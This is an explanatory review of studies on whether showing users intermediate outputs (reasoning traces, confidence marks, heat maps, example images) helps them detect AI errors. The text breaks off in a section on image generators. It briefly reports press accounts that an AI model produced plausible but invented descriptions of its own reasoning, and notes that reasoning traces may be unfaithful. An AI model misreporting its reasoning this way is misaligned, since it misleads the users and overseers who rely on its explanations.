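# Showing users the intermediate outputs of generative AI: does it help them catch errors, and what does it cost?

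## What lies behind a generated answer, and how to tell whether seeing it helps

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, code or other material in response to a request, known as a prompt. ChatGPT and Gemini answer in text, while image generators such as DALL-E turn written descriptions into pictures. These systems make mistakes, such as stating falsehoods in fluent prose, citing documents that do not exist and adding unrequested objects to pictures. The person who has to catch these mistakes is often an end user, someone who uses the system's answers but did not build or train it. End users normally see little besides one finished answer.

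A generative AI system produces a good deal of material on the way to its answer, and all of it counts as intermediate output. Researchers and designers have often proposed giving users an inspection interface, a screen or tool for looking at intermediate outputs, so that they can catch errors themselves. Testing whether these interfaces work is hard because people can feel better informed without judging answers any better.

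### From prompt to output

A language model, the kind of program behind a text chatbot, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trace hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, mainly to this procedure, because it selects likely wording, which may be false.

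An interface could show token probabilities, for instance by shading low-probability words. These measure how likely the model was to produce each word, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model can give a high probability to a popular misconception, and a low probability to each of two synonyms when either would be fine.

Because of the random draw, the same prompt can also yield a different answer on a second run. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines from IBM, calls this generative variability. An application can generate several candidate outputs, which are complete answers or images for the same request. The guidelines leave it to the designer whether to show users all of them or hide the extras.

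Many recent models write a long working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the answer. The model computes each new token from all the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer, but it may not accurately describe what influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed explanation reflects what produced the output, and a trace can read well but have low faithfulness. Some companies replace the trace on screen with a reasoning summary, a shorter text also written by a model.

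Some systems search the web or a company's files and add the retrieved passages to the prompt before the model answers. An interface can display these passages or link to them, but an answer can still misrepresent a relevant passage. If the task calls for calculation, the model may write a formula or a short program, run it and build on the result. An error in any partial result, such as the formula, a filtered table or a subtotal, carries through to the final figure.

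A mechanism in the network called attention gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how strongly that token feeds into the computation of the next one. Software can plot these weights as an attention map. A model has many sets of these weights, and a large weight on a word does not prove that the word caused the output.

Most image generators use diffusion instead. In training, developers add random noise to millions of pictures and teach a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps, while a numerical encoding of the prompt guides every step. The rough layout settles early and the fine detail late. A different starting noise gives a different picture, so alternative candidates are easy to produce. The partly denoised images from these steps are partial results, and an attention map laid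 over the picture can mark the regions where each word of the prompt carried most weight. A picture usually contains no claim that a user could look up, so somebody has to decide what the prompt required before calling the picture right or wrong.

### The case for showing it

Supporters of inspection argue that people cannot judge an answer whose basis they cannot see. Li and colleagues, who are legal scholars, argue that a chatbot can sound just as assured when the model's confidence was low, so users cannot rely on how an answer sounds to warn them of errors. Better models, they add, do not remove this problem and may make it worse, because as average accuracy rises, people generalize from the system's record to the answer in front of them and verify less. If only 0.1 or 0.2 percent of answers on some legal or medical matter are wrong, users will have great trouble telling which ones. On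 this view, an answer deserves trust only if users can trace the reasoning, see how confident the system was and notice what it left out.

A more practical argument is that checking an answer would take less effort if an intermediate output pointed to the doubtful part. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, point out that generative systems quickly produce long, polished material. Checking all of it takes work, and users often judge it by its fluency, its length and how quickly it appeared instead.

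Li and colleagues make a case for what users need, but they report no experiment in which users did better after getting it. They also cite press reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has produced plausible but invented accounts of its own reasoning. Such an account gives users more to read without helping them judge the answer.

### Fok and Weld's condition

Fok and Weld (2023) set a stricter test in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the answer is correct. Insight into how the system reached the answer is not enough.

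Their standard example is a maze. A user asks an AI system whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. With only that answer, the user must either trust it blindly or solve the maze, in which case the system has saved no work. If the system also draws its path, the user can see in seconds whether it runs through a wall. The same is true of NP-complete problems in computer science, where a solution appears to be hard to find but is quick to check.

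Small changes to the maze can remove the benefit. If the drawn path hits a wall, the user can tell that this path is wrong, but not whether another exists. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a path to the recommended exit to be of little use, because the user still has to find the routes to the other two. Showing the shortest paths to all three exits would answer the question.

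The same kind of display can therefore work in one task and fail in another. If a system highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace, the reader can confirm "Ulm" at a glance. But suppose a system wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, so the reader accepts the label, although the reviewer calls the film terrible in the closing lines, which aren't highlighted. Sometimes the displayed reason is bad but the answer is right. The user may then reject the answer, and even a user who doesn't has to solve the problem from scratch.

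Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies and record whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. The explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's recommendation and a confidence score also reached complementary performance, so the explanation may have added nothing. The table fits the verification condition well, but it isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. Many of the failures also come from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where no explanation could settle the answer in advance.

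Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A worked solution that a system writes after the fact can help a competent reader check the answer, even if it played no part in producing that answer. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights is perfectly faithful but of no use to that reader. Faithfulness matters more to developers who want to debug a model and to users who want to learn over time where it tends to fail.

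Whether the condition holds also depends on what the user knows. To check a path, a person has to know that paths may not cross walls. A newcomer to statistics may have only a derivation's confident tone to judge it by, even if a statistician could verify it in a minute.

### How people check answers now

Most people report that they check generative AI output for mistakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. An open question then asked whether, why and how they check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent check at least sometimes, including 13 percent who always do, and 24 percent check rarely or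 never. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, commonly through a search engine. About 11 percent check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but Kelley and colleagues note that this misses errors that do not look suspicious. People who skip checking said that the task was trivial, that they trusted the system, or that checking would take up the time the system had saved.

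Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a similar pattern among 1,000 Americans who use a chatbot at least once a month, also in May 2025. Nearly 95 percent verify answers some of the time, 39 people never do and 14 always do. Looking things up online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common. Few people therefore do for themselves what a display of confidence or candidate outputs would do for them.

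A person who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say they "sometimes" check. Records of behavior show much lower rates per answer. The Pew Research Center followed 900 US adults through nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked a source link inside it 1 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates of reference use, at about 22 percent for hovering over references and 12 percent for clicking on them. The sample is very small, but the students were told to assess accuracy, and people without that instruction probably click less. Even at work, where a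 wrong answer can have consequences, 52 percent of respondents never or rarely clicked the sources in a human resources tool, according to *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026).

Clicks don't capture other ways of checking, such as asking the chatbot for its evidence. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for these in two large collections of chat logs that users had made public or agreed to share. They took 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, and had a language model classify the messages. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7 percent of these. This questioning was concentrated in some conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 70 percent of the answers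 in the most skeptical tenth.

The answers in these logs gave users little to inspect. Biswas and Lin found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 percent of them and a web address in 1.33 percent. The word patterns used to identify appeals to authority were right only about two-thirds of the time, and correcting for this would lower the ratio of appeals to web addresses from 24 to 1 to roughly 16 to 1. The exported logs may also have lost links that users saw on their screens, and they don't show whether users looked something up elsewhere without mentioning it. Users who received a reasoning trace leaned toward disputing the answer in one collection and toward asking for support in the other, so the logs don't show a consistent effect of traces on users.

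Trust seems to reduce checking. In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who already trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, and no other trait predicted checking as strongly. Knowing how chatbots work did not affect whether participants checked, but it made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A polished product may also reduce checking. According to Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, users whose conversations with Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program, were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* reports that the sample was nearly 10,000 conversations, 12.3 percent of which had a finished product. These differences are small, and people may well test a program by running it outside the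 chat, which the conversations would not show.

### What people ask to see

People can want information on the screen even if they rarely click on it. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 end users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers in several countries. Respondents read about an everyday query with little at stake and picked the three features they would find most useful. Most picked an explanation (74 percent) and sources (64 percent), and 48 percent picked an indication of confidence. When the query concerned health, the share of end users who wanted to know what the system should not be used for rose from 12 to 44 percent.

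End users were also the least satisfied. Only 28 percent thought that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers. To find the largest shortfalls, Smith and colleagues put each feature's importance on a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said their usual tool offers it. Among end users, the gap for confidence indicators was 55 points. This measure is crude because it subtracts a percentage of people from an importance rating, and it leaves out everyone who did not know whether their tool had the feature. The survey's 13 features did not include alternative answers or partial results, so it does not show how many people would want them.

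Warren and colleagues also found that people want confidence marks, with 79 percent of respondents considering it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about a health question. In interviews, however, eight users interpreted "confidence" in several ways. Some took "85 percent confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, or as its closeness to the source. Confidence marks can also give users a reason to stop checking. One person understood high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to.

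### Measuring whether users judge better

Users can want an explanation, and like the one they get, and still fail to keep the right answers and discard the wrong ones. Researchers can determine whether the interface helps by using answers they already know to be right or wrong and counting how many of each kind people accept with and without it.

Two rates carry most of the information. Acceptance of right answers is the share of the right answers that users accept. Acceptance of wrong answers is the share of the wrong answers that they accept, and each such case is an instance of over-reliance. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second:

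discrimination = acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers

The difference between the rates at which users accept right and wrong answers is zero when they accept both equally often, however they feel about their own judgment. It is 100 percentage points when they accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. When users can only accept or reject an answer, every rejection of a right answer is a false alarm, which Passi and colleagues call under-reliance.

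Take 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and two imaginary interfaces.

| What users see | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Discrimination | False alarms | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) | 20 points | 20 | 60 |
| Interface A | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 20 points | 10 | 60 |
| Interface B | 35 (70%) | 10 (20%) | 50 points | 15 | 75 |

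With interface A, users accept 70 answers instead of 50, but they make exactly as many correct decisions as before. Both acceptance rates rise by 20 points, so users accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, and discrimination does not change. Users would still probably describe themselves as more trusting and better informed, and a company could truthfully report that false alarms had halved. Interface B does help, although users trust the answers less and accept only 45.

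This comparison depends on the even split between right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 answers are right and the percentages in the table stay the same. Without an interface, users accept 54 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, for 60 correct decisions. Interface A raises that to 76 (72 right answers accepted, 4 wrong ones rejected), although users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a system is usually right, making users more trusting improves their score, and accepting every answer unread would raise it to 90. Fok and Weld suspect that some of the reported successes of AI explanations arose this way. A rise in overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence for an interface unless the study also reports how often users accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

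Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes at all. If an AI system is right 99.999 percent of the time and a person 60 percent, deferring to the system is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the system can be expected to do better than the person. They also show that people who can always tell when a system is right may gain little from its help. If the system is right only 10 percent of the time, a person who scores 80 percent alone reaches 82 with its help, and one who scores 50 reaches 55. The objection to grading by outcomes has more force against judging a single decision than against comparing two groups over many answers, where luck evens out and the acceptance rates show which way the interface moved people's judgment.

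Passi and colleagues raise a problem more specific to generative systems, which is that the measures assume an answer is either right or wrong and that somebody knows which. A summary with nine correct sentences and one false one fits neither column of the table. Researchers can get around this by asking participants to mark the false sentence. A false alarm is then a correct sentence that a participant has marked.

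## Heat maps and examples that explain image classifiers

Many early experiments on showing people the workings of a neural network used image classifiers. An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each label is right or wrong, so researchers can count how many right and wrong labels people accept. Designers show a heat map for much the same reason they show a reasoning trace, hoping that users will notice when the system has relied on the wrong thing.

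### Computing a heat map

A typical classifier is a convolutional neural network, which passes the picture through a series of layers. Each layer contains many pattern detectors, called channels. Each channel produces a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the picture. The final part of the network turns the last set of grids into a score for every label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. A heat map divides the credit for one label's score among the parts of the picture.

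*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) sorts the methods by where their information comes from. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The raw map is speckled, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the picture and averages their maps. Masking methods hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes. One of them, ExtremalPerturb, searches for a small region, say 20 percent of the picture, that keeps the output stable when everything else is blacked out. Other methods train a separate network to predict the heat map directly.

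Grad-CAM, the method that appears most often in the experiments below, is layer-based, meaning that it uses the grids inside the network. It works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the grids from the last convolutional layer. For an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels, one common network produces 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 numbers.
2. Choose a label and calculate the gradient of its score with respect to every number in every grid, which is how much the score would rise if that number rose slightly.
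3. Average the gradients within each grid. This gives each channel a single weight, positive if its pattern counts for the label and negative if it counts against.
4. Multiply each grid by its channel's weight and add the grids together, position by position.
5. Set negative totals to zero, enlarge the result to the size of the picture and color it.

In symbols, with A_k(p) for the value of channel k at position p and w_k for that channel's weight:

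heat(p) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(p))

For example, a network might have two channels, each a 2 by 2 grid. Channel A has a weight of 2, with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Channel B has a weight of −1, with a 2 in both bottom squares and zeros elsewhere. The weighted sum is 8 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −2 in both bottom squares. After step 5, only the top left corner is hot.

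Many networks compute a label's score by averaging each grid, multiplying the averages by the channel weights and adding a constant. In the example, both grids average 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1, plus the constant. The four squares of the weighted sum add up to 8 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 4, which is that 1 multiplied by the number of squares. The same relation holds for every network of this type. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that such a map only rearranges the evidence already summed up in the score and does not separately measure whether the label is right. If a classifier confuses two species of tern because of their bills, the map for the wrong species will mark the bill and look sensible even though the label is wrong.

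### Example images and prototypes

Another kind of explanation shows pictures that the classifier learned from. The software compares the classifier's internal numbers for the new picture with those for every training picture and displays the closest matches, called nearest neighbors. These usually all have the label that the classifier chose, so the explanation is roughly "this is a Caspian tern because it resembles these Caspian terns".

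Prototypes do the same with parts of pictures. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier called ProtoPNet, which learns ten small image patches for each of 200 bird species. It finds the region of a new picture most similar to each patch, adds up the weighted similarities for each species and picks the species with the highest total. ProtoTree arranges its patches as a decision tree and checks for one patch at each fork. Both classifiers use the patches to decide, so the explanation is faithful, which a picture retrieved afterwards may not be. But pilot participants found the full explanations overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues cut down both displays. The ProtoTree for birds has 511 forks.

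More recent software can add prototypes to an existing classifier. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) recombines the channels of a trained network so that each responds to one recognizable pattern, then reverses the operation before the final step, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The user sees a few training pictures for each important channel. Borycki and colleagues object that heat maps may show which parts of an image a model relies on, but not why it reaches a particular decision.

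### Guessing the classifier's mistake

Developers had often promoted heat maps as an aid for untrained users, but usually tested whether the maps raised trust. Shen and Huang tested whether they help people understand errors. They recruited 150 online workers and used ImageNet photographs that a classifier had mislabeled. Each worker saw a photograph and its correct label, read that an algorithm had misidentified it, and tried to pick out the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet labels, so blind guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Some workers also saw five heat maps, with a description of each: three from ExtremalPerturb, one from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad.

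In the first experiment, workers guessed the label correctly 81 percent of the time without heat maps and 73 percent with them. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Mistakes between things that look alike were the easiest to guess, and they made up 47 of the 100 photographs shown without heat maps but only 28 of the 100 shown with them. The second experiment fixed these problems by using the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and different workers in each. Accuracy still fell, from 73 percent without heat maps to 63 percent with them.

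Shen and Huang sorted the mistakes by their apparent cause. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Apparent cause of the mistake | First experiment, no maps | First experiment, maps | Second experiment, no maps | Second experiment, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 76 | 77 | 52 | 57 |
| Classifier labeled another object in the picture | 77 | 83 | 71 | 74 |
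| Two things look alike | 87 | 71 | 84 | 66 |
| Classifier relied on the background or scene | 75 | 54 | 59 | 41 |
| ImageNet's own label was wrong | 78 | 71 | 77 | 67 |
| All mistakes | 81 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The heat maps did significant harm in two rows, look-alikes and backgrounds, in both experiments. In one background error, the classifier labeled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the picture had no curtain. A person who looks at the bathroom can pick "shower curtain" out of five mostly random labels, and five extra images may only distract from that obvious clue. The small gains in the top two rows were not statistically significant, but they make sense because the location of the evidence reveals something about those mistakes.

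All the workers knew from the start that the label was wrong, so the experiment measured how well people understand a known error. It did not directly test whether heat maps help people find errors. Showing five maps at once may also have hidden the benefit of a good one.

### Accepting right and wrong labels

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring whether explanations help people detect errors. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In some, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right. They did not see the label names, so they had to rely on the explanation. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, participants believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the incorrect ones, a gap of about 5 percentage points. The gap was larger with ProtoPNet (73.2 and 53.6 percent) and slightly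 smaller with ProtoTree (66.0 and 62.8 percent).

Kim and colleagues attribute the high belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a claim one has just heard. Their study can't show that the explanations caused this belief, because it had no group without explanations. It left out such a group because participants with neither a label nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge.

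The main task reduced this bias by showing participants four possible predictions side by side, each with its own heat map, and asking which was correct. With Grad-CAM heat maps of birds, participants chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the classifier had been right. When it had been wrong, they chose the true species 26.4 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. In those same cases, they identified the classifier's choice 53.6 percent of the time. The maps evidently helped participants tell which species the classifier had chosen, but gave them almost no help in judging whether that choice was correct.

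Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores.

If people use heat maps to judge a system, a plainly bad map should make them trust it less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, a randomized trial in which 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a neural network's guess. Some saw a heat map from that network, which mostly marked details of the face. Others saw a map from a network that had learned to use the background, or a random map that marked areas away from the face. The age guess always came from the same good network,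 so only the map differed.

Participants guessing ages on their own were off by 10.0 years on average. The average error was 8.4 years for those who saw only the network's guess, 8.0 for those who also saw the good map, 8.5 with the background map and 8.7 with the random one. The differences among the groups that saw the network's guess were not statistically significant. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's answers were to the network's, and the faulty maps did not significantly lower it, even for photographs on which the network was far off. When participants rated how clear and reasonable the maps were, the good maps got 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. Some participants noticed the problem, including one who described the highlighting as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others saw that the map was poor but thought the ages sounded about right and went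 along with them.

Participants could reasonably ignore the maps, because the guesses shown with random maps were as good as those shown with sensible ones. The trial could not rule out a moderate loss of trust, of up to about a year and a half on the measure used, but it does show that people will not reliably treat a bad map as a warning.

Chu and colleagues also gave one group the range of the network's three most likely ages instead of a single guess, and explained that a wide range meant uncertainty. The range came from numbers the network had already computed, and this group's error was 8.0 years, the same as with the good heat maps.

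All these participants were laypeople, and specialists might use explanations better. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, gave six radiologists 36 cases of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A model rated how likely each nodule was to be malignant, and was wrong in half the cases by design. In a third of the cases, the radiologists saw only this rating. In another third, they also saw the model's scores for features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its edge was. In the rest, they saw the scores and an example image for each feature.

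When the model was right, radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with the full explanation than with the rating alone, and the more explanation they saw, the more confident they tended to be in the wrong output. Five of the six said the feature scores had helped them judge malignancy. Six people and twelve cases per condition are too few for firm conclusions, and the radiologists worked from a flat image without the patient's history, which may have made them easier to sway. But Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study of clinicians with a similar result, in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

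### Explanations that allow a comparison

Some visual explanations did help, and they contained information that an ordinary heat map leaves out. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) observe in *One Explanation is Not Enough* that a single heat map suggests the classifier had only one reason for its answer. They divided pictures into 49 squares and searched for the smallest sets of squares that kept the classifier at least 90 percent as confident as it was with the whole picture. Many pictures had several such sets, so a classifier might recognize a goldfinch from any one of several regions.

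Their display, a structured attention graph, starts with three of these sets. Below each set, it removes one square at a time, showing what remains and the classifier's new confidence, until that confidence is low. Sixty students, divided into three groups, answered ten questions each. Each question showed two copies of a picture with different parts covered and asked which copy the classifier would assign to the original label with more confidence. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6 right answers, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those with I-GOS, another heat map. Guessing would average 5. Only the students with the graphs were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

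This is a large effect, but the graph nearly gave participants the answers. Participants answered questions about what happens when parts of a picture disappear, and the graph lists exactly that, with a button to highlight the entries relevant to each option. When Shitole and colleagues removed either the button or the graph's lower levels, scores fell significantly. The result fits Fok and Weld's verification condition, but it doesn't show that the graphs help people find wrong labels, because no question tested that. The graphs also took longer to read.

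Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested whether people can reject wrong labels. Their classifiers find the 50 training pictures most similar to the new one, rerank them by their five best-matching pairs of small patches, and choose the most common label among the top 20. The user sees five training pictures with the predicted label. Boxes show which part of the new picture matched which part of each example, so the user can check, for example, whether two wings really look alike.

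About 60 online participants per method judged labels for bird images, half of which were wrong. Participants who used the better of the two patch-matching classifiers rejected 53.45 percent of the wrong labels, compared with 41.22 percent for those who saw only a label and a confidence score and 33.22 percent for those who saw ordinary nearest neighbors. In one case, both systems labeled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw ordinary neighbors accepted the label, while all three who saw the boxed matches rejected it.

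These groups judged the output of different classifiers, so some of the gap may come from the pictures. People who saw the patch-matching classifier's examples without the boxes are a cleaner comparison. Their overall accuracy was 65.72 percent, against 69.72 percent with the boxes, so marking the matching parts seems to have helped in itself. People with the boxes also raised more false alarms, accepting 85.99 percent of the right labels, compared with 89.87 percent in the group without explanations.

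The result reversed on ImageNet, which mostly contains familiar things. Participants who saw no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.56 percent, while those who saw boxed matches reached 77 to 79 percent. Most people already know what a toaster looks like and don't need examples. For birds, everyone, including the group without explanations, saw six typical pictures of the predicted species before each decision, which may be why ordinary neighbors added so little.

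A classifier usually confuses species that look alike, so when it mislabels a bird, the nearest examples of the predicted species will closely resemble that bird, and the user has no way of knowing that another species would resemble it even more. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by showing the user one example from each of the classifier's five most probable species, instead of five from the top species. This is like drawing the routes to all three exits in Fok and Weld's maze.

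Thirty-three participants saw the usual examples and 27 saw the runners-up. The runners-up raised the share of wrong labels that people rejected from 22.28 to 49.31 percent, but lowered the share of right labels they accepted from 90.99 to 79.78 percent. The table below puts the bird experiments on a common scale, although only rows from the same study are comparable because the classifiers, pictures and instructions differed between studies.

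| Study | What users saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Grad-CAM heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5 points |
| Kim and colleagues | ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% | 20 points |
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | Label and confidence only | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31 points |
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | Ordinary neighbors | 96.3% | 66.8% | 30 points |
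| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | Neighbors with matching parts boxed | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39 points |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues | Examples of the top label | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13 points |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues | Examples of the top five labels | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29 points |

Showing examples of the runner-up labels more than doubled people's ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones, so it did more than make them suspicious. A heat map does not let users compare labels in this way, because it covers one label at a time. A map that highlights a tern's bill, for example, fits several species of tern. Every group in this study saw examples, so the study shows only that showing the runners-up is better than showing examples of the top label alone, and those top-label examples may do harm.

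Whether the change is worthwhile in practice depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, but the classifier itself was right about 89 percent of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, then among 1,000 birds, with 114 wrong labels, the runners-up would help them catch 56 errors instead of 25, but they would also wrongly reject 179 right labels instead of 80. With 31 more errors caught and 99 more false alarms, they would make fewer correct decisions overall. The change could still be worthwhile when a missed error is dangerous and a second look is quick, but probably not for a birdwatcher sorting holiday photographs.

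A simpler arrangement reduces this burden by sending people only the doubtful cases. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen calculated the accuracy of accepting the classifier's label when its confidence was high and having people judge the remaining images without any explanation. On ImageNet, this combination was 88.63 percent accurate, compared with 86.11 percent for the classifier alone.

### Human studies since 2025

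Recent experiments support the view that the choice of examples matters. Ford and Keane (2022) had earlier found, in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, that English speakers had more trouble telling right labels from wrong ones for digits in Kannada, an Indian script they could not read, than for familiar numerals. They also described a previous study in which people judged a classifier's errors as less incorrect when they were shown neighbors (similar examples) than when they were given no explanation.

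*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes software meant to fix this. The software constructs an average image of each digit and identifies the regions that matter most for recognizing it. It then shows the three training images closest to the average in those regions. These are less similar to the user's image than ordinary neighbors, but more typical of the predicted digit. If the label is wrong, users should find it easier to see that the examples don't match their image.

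Ninety-eight participants rated how correct the labels were from 1 to 5. For wrong labels, the average was 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with ordinary neighbors. For right labels, the averages were 4.33 and 4.35. So typical examples made errors easier to notice without the loss of trust in right labels that came with runner-up species and boxed matches. The improvement is modest, and this study also had no group that saw no examples.

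Much other recent work on heat maps doesn't measure whether people catch errors. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) criticizes the field's continued use of simple satisfaction questionnaires. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether heat maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a behavioral measure, in which participants learn to predict a simulated classifier's output from heat maps of varying correctness. This is closer to Shen and Huang's test of understanding than to a test of whether users can reject wrong outputs.

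Chapagai and colleagues asked whether heat maps contain any information that could warn a reader of a false finding. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the classifiers reported were false, so a warning would have been useful. For each reported finding, the researchers calculated how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest, where a reader would expect it to be. They compared this with the classifier's confidence, measured as how far its output exceeded the threshold for reporting a finding.

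A useful warning sign should give right findings higher scores than wrong ones. If one right and one wrong finding are picked at random, random scores would rank the right one higher 50 percent of the time. At the original hospital, scores based on how concentrated the heat map was on the chest did so 48 percent of the time for one classifier and 52 percent for the other, while confidence scores did so 65 and 66 percent of the time. Adding the heat map measure to a detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point. For one classifier, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Vietnam, so a rule learned at the original hospital made the detector worse in Vietnam.

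The test did not include radiologists, who might notice things in a heat map that a single measure of concentration misses. But the maps often point to the wrong place. On a set of X-rays that radiologists had also marked, the hottest point of the better classifier's Grad-CAM map fell inside the abnormality 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for the radiologists' marks. In Vietnam, 57 percent of that classifier's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half of the findings with the most chest-centered heat maps reduced this to 50 percent, while keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42 percent.

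## Tools that open up image generators

With image classifiers, researchers could count how often people rejected wrong labels. A generated picture has no label to check, but designers have still built tools that show users its half-finished versions, the regions linked to each word of the prompt, or the text that the image model received, which is not always what the user typed.

### Turning noise into a picture

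Most of these tools run on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and modify. Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Explainer*, break its work into stages for people with no background in machine learning:

1. The software splits the prompt into tokens, and a text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers. The encoder learned from pictures paired with captions, so its numbers for "bunny" carry information about what bunnies look like.
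2. A random number generator fills a small grid with noise. The grid is a compressed version of the picture to come. A starting number called the seed determines the noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture.
3. A neural network takes the noisy grid and the encoded prompt and estimates how much of each number in the grid is noise.
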